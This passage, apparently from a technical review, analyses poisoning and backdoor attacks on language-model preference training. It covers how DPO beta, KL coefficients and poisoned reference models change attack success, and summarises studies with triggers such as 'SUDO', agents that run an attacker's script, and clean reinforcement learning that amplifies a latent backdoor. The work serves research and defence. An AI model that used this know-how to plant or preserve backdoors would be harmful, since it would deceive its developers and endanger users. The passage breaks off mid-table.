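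A smaller beta weakens each reversed label but also changes $g$, so the net effect depends on the case. In the simplest case, all comparisons differ along one feature, all the honest labels agree, and the loss has no extra term on the parameters. To make the policy prefer the wrong responses by 10 nats, the attacker must then reverse a share $\sigma(10\beta)$ of the labels, which is 52% at beta 0.01, 73% at beta 0.1 and 99.995% at beta 1. A lower beta makes this attack easier, as in the experiment on Llama 2.

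The loss that Yang and colleagues analyse includes a term, absent from standard DPO, that pulls the parameters towards the reference. The number of reversals needed to overcome that term grows as beta falls, so in their full model a very low beta can make the attack harder again.

They also tried their attacks on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In one test with 50 comparisons, both methods found the exact 7 labels that had to be reversed. The trained policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the attacker's target. They had built the target from a known set of reversals, so the test shows that an attacker can find a successful set when one exists, but it doesn't measure how often such a set exists.

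### The same beta in other attacks

Hillel and colleagues also used a beta of 0.1, but mainly with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes instead of comparisons. They trained rank-16 adapters on Zephyr-7B-beta. The three studies share a nominal beta but differ in almost everything else that determines how far a policy moves:

| Study | Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs |
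|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | 0.1 | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 to 5 |
| Dutta and colleagues | DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Hillel and colleagues, multiple choice | KTO | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Hillel and colleagues, open-ended | KTO | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 |

Their results differ just as widely. Pathmanathan and colleagues found almost no backdoor in Llama 2 7B after poisoning a random 1% of the data. Dutta and colleagues report an attack success rate of 68% for the same model with "SUDO" in 1% of the data. They had tuned their training settings on this attack, poisoned only violent prompts, and also used poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning.

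The 68% also overstates the effect of the trigger. When Dutta and colleagues replaced "SUDO" with angry sentences that were not in this model's training data, it still answered harmfully 49% of the time, so only about 19 points of the success rate seem to depend on the trigger. Their check for unintended harm is little help here. Only 50 of its 200 prompts are violent requests without a trigger, so the model's 23% could mean that it answered nearly all 50 harmfully.

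Hillel and colleagues tried to train a model to treat a fictional animal as real, using 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. On multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the attacker's prompts. When they repeated the attack with DPO, the model picked it 11% of the time. That gap is large, although they call the effects comparable. They matched the other settings as closely as they could but don't state the DPO beta.

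Beta also works differently in KTO. In DPO, an example that the policy gets badly wrong keeps nearly full weight. In the KTO loss that Hillel and colleagues use, the weight is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u$ is beta times the example's log-ratio, measured from a baseline and with its sign reversed for a downvote. The weight is highest at $u = 0$ and falls in both directions. With a larger beta, it falls sooner for examples that strongly contradict the policy, which could give KTO a protection against some poison that DPO lacks. This doesn't explain why KTO was more vulnerable than DPO in this experiment.

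In Hillel and colleagues' experiment with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones raised the rate at which the KTO-trained model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Pathmanathan and colleagues saw little effect from 425 random poisoned comparisons at the same beta. The results may differ because one false claim is presumably easier to teach than general harmfulness, and because Hillel and colleagues used a learning rate about seven times as high.

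Hillel and colleagues got weaker results in their open-ended tests. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers, but at the usual amounts of poison it didn't repeat the fictional or financial claims. It took 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 to get poisoned answers 16% of the time. For these tests, they cut the learning rate to a fifth and trained for three epochs to keep the model from collapsing. Beta stayed at 0.1, but the difference from the multiple-choice results reflects these training changes as well as a harder test.

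## What happens when the reference model already carries a backdoor?

A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's behavior, so a clean reference makes a new backdoor harder to install. But if an attacker has poisoned the reference model's training data, harmful answers to triggered prompts may already be common before preference training starts. In that case, the penalty is small if the policy keeps those answers and larger if training removes them.

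### The penalty works in both directions

Suppose a clean reference model answers a triggered prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, and a reference poisoned during SFT does so 90% of the time. A policy that always answers harmfully has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the clean reference and 0.1 from the poisoned one. For a policy that never answers harmfully, the divergences are 0.001 and 2.3 nats. The table gives the optimal policy's rate of harmful answers when the reward model scores harmful answers 1 point higher, harmless answers 1 point higher, or both the same.

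| KL coefficient | Clean reference, harmful answer 1 point ahead | Poisoned reference, harmful answer 1 point ahead | Poisoned reference, equal rewards | Poisoned reference, harmless answer 1 point ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 96% | 90% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 99.6% | 90% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 96% | over 99.9% | 90% | 0.04% |

Raising the KL coefficient from 0.1 to 1 almost eliminates the backdoor when the reference model is clean, but preserves it when the reference model is poisoned and the reward is not.

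The equal-reward column matters because many rewards don't distinguish backdoored behaviour from clean behaviour. For example, a reward based only on whether a program passes its tests gives secure and insecure versions the same score. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences in which several answers earned exactly the same reward. GRPO, DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty all preserved the reference's preferences among the tied answers at coefficients of 0.04 and above. Without a penalty, the policies settled on one of the tied answers regardless of context. For GRPO, the shift between these outcomes occurred at a coefficient between 0.003 and 0.02. These models had no backdoors, but the result supports the prediction that a penalty preserves behaviour that doesn't affect the reward.

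An honest reward can also be too weak to overcome the reference's preference for a worse answer. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* shows that the optimal policy still prefers the worse answer if the reference's log-odds in favour of it exceed the reward gap divided by beta. The poisoned reference above favours the harmful answer by 2.2 nats, so a 1-point reward gap can't reverse that preference once beta exceeds 0.46.

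DPO has a related problem, because its loss measures only improvement over the reference. Suppose the reference favors the harmful answer over the harmless one by 10 nats, and training reduces that lead to 4 nats. At beta 0.1, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.44, which looks like progress, but the policy still chooses the harmful answer over the harmless one 98% of the time. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* warns that such a policy can get stuck because the gradient fades. How serious this is depends on beta. At beta 0.1, the pair's gradient weight has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.35, so training would continue to correct it, but at beta 1 the weight has fallen to 0.002 and progress has nearly stopped.

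A KL penalty towards a poisoned reference can even hinder an attacker. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents in which poisoned SFT can damage general ability and GRPO then restores it. The GRPO stage sets the KL coefficient to zero because a penalty towards the SFT checkpoint would pull the policy back to its degraded state.

These calculations apply only to prompts that occur in training. A developer who doesn't know about the trigger may never train on a triggered prompt, in which case neither the reward nor the KL penalty directly affects the model's responses to such prompts. Whether the backdoor survives then depends on how training on ordinary prompts generalises to triggered ones.

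### Poison split between two training stages

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested attacks on several stages of the same pipeline, using Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. They poisoned some of the refusal examples by adding an ordinary sentence as the trigger and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. They then applied either DPO or reward modeling followed by PPO, using the harmless portion of Anthropic's preference data. They set the DPO beta to 0.1 and the PPO coefficient to 0.3.

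Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 of them) gave an attack success rate above 90% after SFT alone. Clean DPO or clean PPO then brought the rate close to zero in every model, despite the poisoned reference model.

When they poisoned the preference data too, the result depended on the method. The table shows DPO results for Qwen3 1.7B. The counts are correct only if they used all 42,537 comparisons.

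| Poisoned share of 4,500 refusal examples | Poisoned share of DPO comparisons | Total altered examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (180) | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| 0 | 1.5% (638) | 638 | 92.8% |
| 0 | 2% (851) | 851 | 100% |
| 0.5% (about 22) | 1% (425) | about 447 | 100% |
| 2% (90) | 0.5% (212) | about 302 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare the second and fourth rows as two ways to use a poisoning budget of 1.5%. They conclude that splitting the poison works better, and the split attack also reached a high success rate sooner. Adding the percentages is misleading, though, because the two datasets differ so much in size. The split attack altered about 190 fewer examples than the DPO-only attack. The last row, which they describe as having a greater total budget, has fewer altered examples than the split attack. The gap between 92.8% and 100% is also only 18 of the 250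 test prompts.

The paper says each attack seems negligible when tested alone, and calls this the "single-attacker illusion". That description fits SFT poisoning followed by clean training, but not an attack on DPO alone, which succeeds 92.8% of the time.

Under PPO, the attack worked only when both the SFT data and the preference comparisons were poisoned. Poisoning 5% of the comparisons (about 2,130) with a clean SFT stage gave a success rate near zero. Poisoning the SFT stage as well made the attack succeed in the three larger models. In Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples was enough to clearly separate the reward scores of triggered and ordinary responses. Qwen3 1.7B resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned.

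### Can reference probabilities explain the results?

The PPO results fit the reference-probability argument well. At a KL coefficient of 0.3, if the reference model answers harmfully 0.1% of the time, the reward model must favour harmful answers by 2.1 points before they become the majority. If the reference model answers harmfully 90% of the time, harmful answers remain the majority unless the reward model favours refusals by more than 0.66 points. A poisoned reward model that merely scored the two equally after the trigger would therefore be enough to keep harmful answers in the majority.

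This explanation is an inference, because Sanderson and colleagues didn't vary the KL coefficient or report the measured KL or the scale of the rewards. The poisoned checkpoint was also both the reference and the policy's starting point, so it made the policy sample harmful answers more often from the start and also reduced the KL penalty for keeping them. If the rate of harmful answers stayed at its starting value, one pass through 2,130 triggered prompts would yield about two of them at 0.1% and about 1,900 at 90%.

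Two extra runs could separate the effect of exploration from that of the KL penalty. One would start from the poisoned checkpoint and use a clean reference, and the other would start from a clean checkpoint and use the poisoned reference. Exploration would be the better explanation if the attack succeeded only in the first run, and the penalty would be if it succeeded only in the second.

DPO doesn't depend on exploration, so a backdoor already in the reference model adds to the shift in log-odds that training produces. Suppose the poisoned comparisons shift the log-odds by 8 nats. If the reference model answers harmfully 0.1% of the time, the trained policy will do so 75% of the time. If the reference model starts at 5%, the policy will reach 99.4%. This may be why Sanderson and colleagues found the two attacks additive under DPO but complementary under PPO. But DPO also trained all the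 weights, while PPO trained low-rank adapters with a learning rate 16 times as high.

The results from clean training are weaker evidence about the penalty. Clean preference data didn't contain the trigger, so the penalty never directly kept the policy close to the reference model's harmful answers. The policy learned to refuse harmful requests in general, and the refusals evidently carried over to requests with the trigger sentence. These runs therefore don't show whether honest labels on triggered prompts could overcome a poisoned reference at a coefficient of 0.3.

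Two further tests support the idea that the reference model's behaviour on the specific trigger matters. In one, the SFT and preference attackers used different triggers on Llama-3 8B, poisoning 1% of the refusal examples and 3% of the PPO comparisons. After PPO, the SFT trigger caused no measurable change in reward scores, and the preference trigger caused almost none. As the argument predicts, a backdoor for one trigger apparently did little to help install a backdoor for another. But this test used less preference poison than the main runs, which could also explain the weak result.

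The other test ran SFT, DPO and PPO in sequence, with the DPO checkpoint as the reference for PPO. After poisoned SFT and clean DPO, PPO did not restore the backdoor, even with a reward model trained on comparisons that were 5% poisoned. When the DPO data was also poisoned, the backdoor persisted through PPO. The results were similar for Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B. The reference's current rate of harmful answers seems to matter more than whether it once had a backdoor.

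The three-stage run also counts against Sanderson and colleagues' conclusion that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it, because reactivation failed in that run. Their two-stage attacks didn't test reactivation, since poisoned preference training started while the SFT backdoor was still active.

Qwen3 1.7B's resistance is harder to explain. If its SFT backdoor was as strong as those of the larger models, a poisoned reward should have preserved it too. Its reward model may have learned the poison less well, but a low reference probability is unlikely to be the reason.

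### Does this explain the earlier PPO experiment?

Rando and Tramèr's threshold of about 5% may depend on their reference model, which had also trained on poisoned data. With a clean reference model, 5% might have failed, as it did for Sanderson and colleagues.

Rando and Tramèr saw no backdoor after SFT alone, but SFT could still have given the backdoor a significant head start. They used greedy decoding, which could have hidden a rise in harmful answers from 0.1% to 5%. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, that rise would reduce by 0.4 points the reward gap needed for the policy to favor harmful answers. PPO would also initially sample harmful answers about 50 times as often.

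However, they claim that the attack also works with benign SFT data. This suggests that a poisoned reference isn't essential, but it doesn't imply that the threshold would stay at 5% without one.

The two results could also differ because the clean SFT models started out giving harmful answers at different rates. Sanderson and colleagues trained on thousands of explicit refusals, whereas Rando and Tramèr's SFT model presumably still gave more harmful answers that training could reinforce, since PPO later made it substantially safer. This explanation also depends on the reference's probabilities but doesn't require any SFT poison. The studies also used different models, triggers and success measures, and perhaps different KL coefficients. The reference-probability argument makes the two results compatible, but neither study includes the comparison needed to confirm it.

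### Backdoors that start in pretraining

A reference model can be poisoned even if all the post-training data is clean. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison in 0.1% of the corpus. They then turned the models into command-line agents using clean SFT, DPO and GRPO. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued a command to download and run the attacker's script.

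Hu and colleagues used a beta of 0.2 for DPO, with the frozen SFT checkpoint as the reference. For GRPO, they used a KL coefficient of 0.02 with the low-variance estimator (K3) in the loss, but they don't name the reference model.

The headline measure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 sampled responses contains the attacker's command. The table also gives the share of individual responses that do, which is closer to the attack success rates in the other experiments. The table covers the stronger of two ways of writing the poison and averages three runs.

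| Model and trigger | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary file path | Any of 32 responses | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4B, ordinary file path | Single response | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| 4B, rare string | Any of 32 responses | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| 4B, rare string | Single response | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 1.7B, ordinary file path | Any of 32 responses | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
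| 1.7B, ordinary file path | Single response | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |

In the 4B model with the file-path trigger, the SFT checkpoint already issued the attacker's command in almost half of its responses to triggered prompts. DPO and GRPO hardly changed this rate, and the small differences between stages are well within the variation between runs. After SFT, for example, the rate ranged from 31% to 58% across runs.

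The experiment doesn't show that the KL penalty preserved the backdoor. The DPO stage used conversations about harmlessness, and the GRPO stage used 200 shell tasks unrelated to the attack. Neither stage was designed to reward or punish the attacker's command after a trigger, and the penalty would have acted directly on triggered prompts only if some had appeared in the training data by chance.

The results probably differ from Sanderson and colleagues' more because of the content and amount of training than because of beta. Sanderson and colleagues' clean comparisons trained the model to refuse the kind of request that the backdoor made it answer, while Hu and colleagues' comparisons didn't address which shell commands to issue. Sanderson and colleagues' DPO stage also ran for about 2,660 steps if it used the full dataset, compared with about 220 for Hu and colleagues, and its learning rate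 was five times as high. Hu and colleagues' policy may have stayed close to its reference because it had little training.

With much less poison, the backdoor became rare but didn't always vanish. In a single run of the 4B model with the rare-string trigger and poison in 0.0005% of the corpus, the agent issued the command in 0.07% of its responses after GRPO, a rate most tests would miss.

### When clean training strengthens a backdoor

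A model whose backdoor rarely activates isn't necessarily safe. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a weak backdoor during SFT in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The backdoor made the models send questions to the attacker's server, which returned correct answers. After SFT, the models did this in 0% to 0.2% of their responses. GRPO on clean data then raised the rate to 40–98% on training prompts and 13–30% on held-out prompts in the main experiments.

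The attacker didn't touch the reward or the reinforcement-learning data. The server's answers were usually better than the model's own, so using the server earned a higher reward. In one Qwen3-8B run, accuracy rose from 44% to 97% as use of the server rose from 2% to 97%.

In the main Qwen3-8B run, Lai and colleagues recorded no use of the server on training prompts for the first 144 steps, but nearly every response used it by step 300. In a version with a trigger, the rate on held-out prompts rose from about 1% to 30% when the trigger was present and stayed at zero when it was absent. The trigger was a common multiple-choice instruction that also appeared in the reinforcement-learning data, so GRPO could directly reinforce the behaviour that followed it.

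Lai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04 for Qwen3-8B but don't say which checkpoint was the reference, and they give no KL setting for Claude Haiku 4.5. If the Qwen3-8B reference was the poisoned SFT checkpoint, the optimal-policy formula predicts that this coefficient would be far too small to stop the amplification. Using the server added roughly 0.5 to the average reward, so the log-odds of using it should rise by about 13 nats, enough to take a behaviour from 0.1% to 99.8%. Keeping it below 50% would require a coefficient of about 0.08 or more. The calculation is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses and the form of the KL penalty is unknown.

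A reference model with a 0.1% backdoor rate looks almost clean, but it is very different from one that has never seen the poison. An ordinary model would hardly ever produce this server's address. If its probability were one in a trillion, the same 13-nat increase would leave the behaviour at less than one in a million. Raising the rate from one in a trillion to 0.1% takes about 21 nats, so SFT would have supplied most of the total increase while the backdoor was still hard to notice.

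Exploration leads to the same conclusion, because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its samples. Each GRPO step for Qwen3-8B generated 64 responses, so a behaviour with a rate of 0.1% would appear about once every 16 steps. A truly clean model would never produce it during the run. Lai and colleagues also tried a weaker SFT backdoor with the same 600 steps of GRPO, and it didn't grow, as expected if the behaviour was too rare to reinforce. They didn't test whether a lower KL coefficient or more training would have changed the result.

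In these experiments, clean post-training suppressed a backdoor that conflicted with the behavior it trained, did not change one that was unrelated to the training, and amplified one that earned more reward. None of the studies varied the KL coefficient, so we don't know how much the penalty contributed to these outcomes.

### What to disclose about a reference's history

Naming the reference checkpoint isn't enough, because two checkpoints with the same architecture and the same role can give very different results. Even the basic details are incomplete in these studies:

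| Study | Stage | KL coefficient or DPO beta | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | 0.1 | SFT checkpoint |
| Sanderson and colleagues | PPO | 0.3 | SFT checkpoint, or DPO checkpoint in the three-stage runs |
| Hu and colleagues | DPO | 0.2 | SFT checkpoint |
| Hu and colleagues | GRPO | 0.02 | Not named |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 0.04 | Not named |
| Lai and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GRPO | Not reported | Not named |

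To make the results interpretable, an experimenter should also disclose:

- every earlier stage that contained poison, with the number of altered examples and the size of the dataset;
- whether each stage used the same trigger, and whether triggered prompts appeared in the later training data;
- how often the reference shows the attacker's behaviour on triggered prompts before preference training, based on repeated sampling and with the number of samples;
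- the result of the same preference attack with a clean reference.

A test with too few samples can easily miss a weak backdoor. If none of 500 responses shows the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, which is three times the highest starting rate that Lai and colleagues amplified. If the target behaviour is known, the experimenter can also compute its probability under the reference and compare that with its probability under a model that never saw the poison. This comparison would show a 20-nat increase in log-probability even if the behaviour never appeared in a sample.

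An experimenter who downloads a pretrained model usually can't rule out that its pretraining data was poisoned, so they should call the reference model clean only with respect to the training stages they controlled.

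## What happens when the reference is updated or the penalty is removed?

The calculations so far assume a single round of preference training with one fixed reference model. But many developers train in several rounds, and some replace the reference with the latest policy between rounds, which lets the policy move as far again. Others use a loss that has no reference, or set the KL coefficient to zero. In theory, each of these changes loosens the limit on a poisoned reward's effect. The experimental evidence is much weaker, because few experimenters have changed the reference or the penalty while holding everything else fixed.

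### Resetting the reference after each round

Let $\pi_0$ be the original reference. By the optimal-policy formula, a fully trained first round produces a policy $\pi_1$ proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. If the developer then makes $\pi_1$ the reference and trains on the same reward, the second round multiplies by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $k$ rounds,

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/k)}$$

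This is the optimal policy for a single round at a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Three rounds at 0.3 therefore have the same optimal policy as one round at 0.1. If the rounds use different coefficients, their reciprocals add up to the reciprocal of the equivalent single-round coefficient.

The table applies this to the earlier worked example, with beta at 0.3 in every round. In that example, the original reference model answers a triggered prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time, and the poisoned reward model scores harmful answers 1 point higher than harmless ones.

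| Round | Harmful answers | KL from current reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.92 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.63 | 6.4 |

Even at a beta of 1, seven rounds would raise the rate to 52%.

The third column shows how a reset can mislead a developer who monitors KL. Measured from the current reference, the divergence on triggered prompts never exceeds 0.92 nats, and the three figures add up to 1.6, but the final policy is 6.4 nats from the original reference. To see the full movement, the developer has to keep the original checkpoint and measure from that.

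The equivalence holds only if each round reaches its optimum. When training stops early, the penalty has had little time to act, so a reset removes less. The simple gradient-descent model of DPO from the section on DPO beta shows the difference. At beta 0.1, the short run moves the log-ratio gap by 4.4 nats, and splitting the same training into three rounds with resets moves it by 4.8. The long run moves it by 46 nats without resets and by 103 when split into three rounds. By the end of the unbroken long run, the pairs have only about 1% of their maximum gradient weight, because the policy has moved far from the reference. A reset returns the gap to zero and the weight to 50%.

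### Fresh data between rounds

In practice, the reward usually changes between rounds. If round $i$ uses reward $r_i$ and the developer resets the reference to the latest policy after each round, the final policy after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{(r_1 + \dots + r_k)/\beta}$, so every earlier reward keeps its full effect. If the developer keeps the original reference throughout, the fully trained policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r_k/\beta}$, so earlier rewards have no effect.

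Clean data therefore has different effects in the two cases. In the table, harmful answers score 1 point higher than harmless ones in a poisoned round, 1 point lower in an honest round, and the same in a neutral round. Beta is again 0.3, and the starting rate is 0.1%.

| Three rounds | Harmful answers, reference reset each round | Harmful answers, original reference kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, poisoned, poisoned | 96% | 2.7% |
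| Poisoned, poisoned, neutral | 44% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned, poisoned, honest | 2.7% | 0.004% |

If the reference is reset to the current policy before each round, a clean round removes the backdoor only to the extent that its reward favours harmless answers on triggered prompts. A round whose reward is neutral on those prompts leaves the backdoor unchanged. If the original reference is kept, a neutral round removes the backdoor entirely, because the penalty pulls the policy back toward that reference and no reward opposes it.

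Both columns cover the case where triggered prompts appear in every round. Fresh clean data will usually lack the trigger, in which case the result depends on how training on ordinary prompts generalises to triggered ones, as in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

Fresh data can also help an attacker who only votes on the model's own responses. These votes can teach the model something only when one response in the pair is harmful and the other isn't. If the policy answers a triggered prompt harmfully 0.1% of the time, 0.2% of pairs are mixed in this way. The share rises to 5% at the 2.7% harmful rate reached after one poisoned round, and to about half at a 44% rate. An attacker who gains a little in the first round would therefore have far more useful pairs to vote on in the second.

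### How developers move the reference

According to *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025), the reference in classical PPO is typically the previous version of the policy, whereas developers who align language models almost always use the initial SFT model. Using the previous policy limits how much the policy changes in one update, but only using the initial model limits the total change and therefore how strong a backdoor can become. In long reinforcement-learning runs, a developer can also copy the policy into the reference at intervals so that a growing penalty doesn't stop learning. Each copy starts a new round in the sense of the derivation above.

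In iterative DPO, the developer samples new responses from the current model, collects preferences between them and runs DPO again. The reference for the new round can be the current model or the original SFT checkpoint. Two projects that both report "iterative DPO at beta 0.1" may therefore differ greatly in how strongly they constrain the final model's drift from the SFT checkpoint.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes two ways to move the reference within a single run, and applies them to DPO, IPO and KTO under the names TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO (for "trust region"). A hard update replaces the reference with the current policy every $\tau$ steps. A soft update makes the reference a moving average of the policy's parameters, adjusted at every step:

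$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the reference follows.

When the reference is a moving average of the policy, the KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually move. If the policy is log-linear, averaging parameters also averages log-odds. If it also adjusts quickly to each new reference, its log-odds of a harmful answer stay above the reference's by the reward gap divided by beta, and the reference closes a share $\alpha$ of that difference at each step. With a reward gap of 1, a beta of 1 and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, the log-odds rise by 0.01 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps they rise by 10 nats, which takes the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 96%. With a fixed reference, the same beta would hold the rate at 0.3% however long training lasted.

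Updating the reference too readily can also harm ordinary training. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024), a study of image generators, treats the penalty as a ball around the reference with a radius roughly proportional to 1/beta. Its method saves a checkpoint every 30 updates and uses the saved models as references. Drawing all the reference samples from the latest checkpoint tended to make training unstable. A developer may therefore have reasons unrelated to poisoning to hold the reference back.

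### Losses without a reference

Some preference losses have no reference model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one reason to remove it. DPO trains the policy's margin relative to the reference, but the responses a user sees depend on the policy's own probabilities. Without the reference, the loss depends on the policy's margin alone.

SimPO replaces DPO's log-ratios with the policy's average log-probability per token:

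$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Beta has a different role here. It scales the policy's own preferences, and a larger value doesn't hold the policy close to anything.

*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that ORPO also uses no separate reference model and combines SFT on the preferred responses with preference training. SLiC-HF, another such loss, also includes an SFT term. In a poisoned comparison, the preferred response is the attacker's, so these SFT terms directly train the model to produce it.

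Without a reference, poisoned pairs may have more influence at the start of training. In DPO, every pair begins with a gradient weight of 0.5, because the policy and the reference are identical. In SimPO, the weight depends on how the starting model ranks the two responses. Suppose $\beta$ is 2, $\gamma$ is 1, and the model's average log-probability per token is −1 for a refusal and −2 for a harmful answer. A clean pair that prefers the refusal has a weight of 0.27, and a poisoned pair that prefers the harmful answer has a weight of 0.95. SimPO would thus give the most weight to the pairs that most contradict the starting model's ranking, whereas a KL penalty penalizes behaviour more when it is improbable under the starting model.

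Reference-free losses still limit how much the policy changes. The gradient of SLiC-HF's comparison term becomes zero once the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin. SimPO's gradient shrinks as the policy learns a pair. In every method, the starting checkpoint, learning rate and number of steps also restrict how far the policy can move.

### Do reference-free losses make poisoning easier?

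The best available comparison is by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks on preference training. They trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's preference data with five losses. Their attack adds the sentence "What do you think?" to some prompts and swaps the chosen and rejected responses, to make the model less helpful or less harmless when a prompt contains that sentence.

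Their "attack success" is the number of points by which the score from ArmoRM, a public reward model, falls between a cleanly trained model and the poisoned model with the trigger, not a share of prompts. Their stealth score is 100 minus the difference between the two models' scores without the trigger, so 100 means the poison didn't change the score on ordinary prompts. The rDPO loss in the table is a version of DPO that corrects for an assumed share of randomly reversed labels.

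| Loss | Reference in the loss? | Attack success, helpfulness | Attack success, harmlessness | Average | Average stealth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 37.2 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 93.5 |
| rDPO | Yes | 37.7 | 19.4 | 28.6 | 95.1 |
| IPO | Yes | 29.5 | 15.9 | 22.7 | 88.4 |
| SLiC-HF | No | 37.3 | 19.6 | 28.4 | 95.4 |
| SimPO | No | 32.9 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 95.7 |

In these runs, the two losses without a reference were slightly harder to poison than DPO. If the reference gave much protection, they should have been the easiest to poison. The only loss that stands out is IPO, which has a reference, as do DPO and rDPO. The differences therefore can't be attributed to the reference.

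Fu and colleagues' comparison also doesn't show that the reference makes no difference, because they don't report beta for DPO, rDPO or SimPO, or an equivalent parameter for IPO or SLiC-HF. If DPO's beta was low, its reference may have barely constrained training, and the comparison would be between several weakly constrained settings. They do report using AdamW with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ (about 21 times the one Pathmanathan and colleagues used), a batch size of 32, one epoch and adapters of rank 16. A useful test would run DPO twice with everything else fixed, once with the usual reference and once with the reference's log-probabilities set to zero.

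Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO resists the attack partly because it reduces overfitting, which fits IPO's finite target for the log-ratio gap. But IPO's stealth score for helpfulness was only 78.6, so its poisoned model differed from the clean one by 21.4 points even without the trigger. The score doesn't show whether the poisoned model was better or worse on ordinary prompts. If it was worse, the trigger itself accounted for only about 8 of the 29.5 points. If it was better, the trigger's effect was about 51 points. IPO may have weakened the backdoor, or it may only have made the damage occur on ordinary prompts too.

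The paper also describes rDPO as more vulnerable than DPO, but rDPO exceeded DPO only on helpfulness, by half a point. With one figure per loss and no repeated runs, a gap that small is not evidence that rDPO is more vulnerable.

Other choices had larger effects than the loss. When Fu and colleagues used DPO to make Llama-3-8B mention Tesla, mentions rose by 6 percentage points with the trigger "What do you think?" and by 97 with "SUDO". Yi-1.5-9B barely responded to this kind of attack after one epoch, and mentions were still below 10% after five.

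They also moved the poison from preference training to SFT, which has no reference either. This raised the average increase in mentions of four targets from 4 to 86 points for Phi-2, from 43 to 95 for Llama-3-8B and from 82 to 97 for Qwen-1.5-14B. The lack of a reference probably doesn't explain the change, because SimPO and SLiC-HF lack one too and resisted the poison at least as well as DPO. A likelier reason is that SFT presents the attacker's text as the correct response, with no competing response in the loss.

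### Reinforcement learning with a zero penalty

Some kinds of reinforcement learning now commonly use a KL coefficient of zero. The documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, lists zero as the default for GRPO and describes omitting the KL term as common practice. The library's configuration for GSPO, a variant of GRPO from Alibaba's Qwen team, also uses zero.

Many such runs still clip their updates. Clipping stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has risen or fallen by about 20% since the responses were sampled. This slows the learning of a backdoor but doesn't limit how strong it can become. Even if 20% were a strict limit on each update, a token's probability could still rise from 0.1% to 96% in 38 updates.

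Three studies have poisoned reinforcement learning with little or no KL penalty, though none of them poisoned human preferences. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) attacks a group of computers that train together and share responses. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a publisher who releases a backdoored agent. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds poisoned tasks to training on problems with checkable answers.

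| Study | Where the poison enters | KL coefficient | Reference | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blagoev and colleagues | Shared completions | 0, 0.01 and 0.1 | Model before training | Nearly 100% at 0; little lower at 0.01 and 0.1 |
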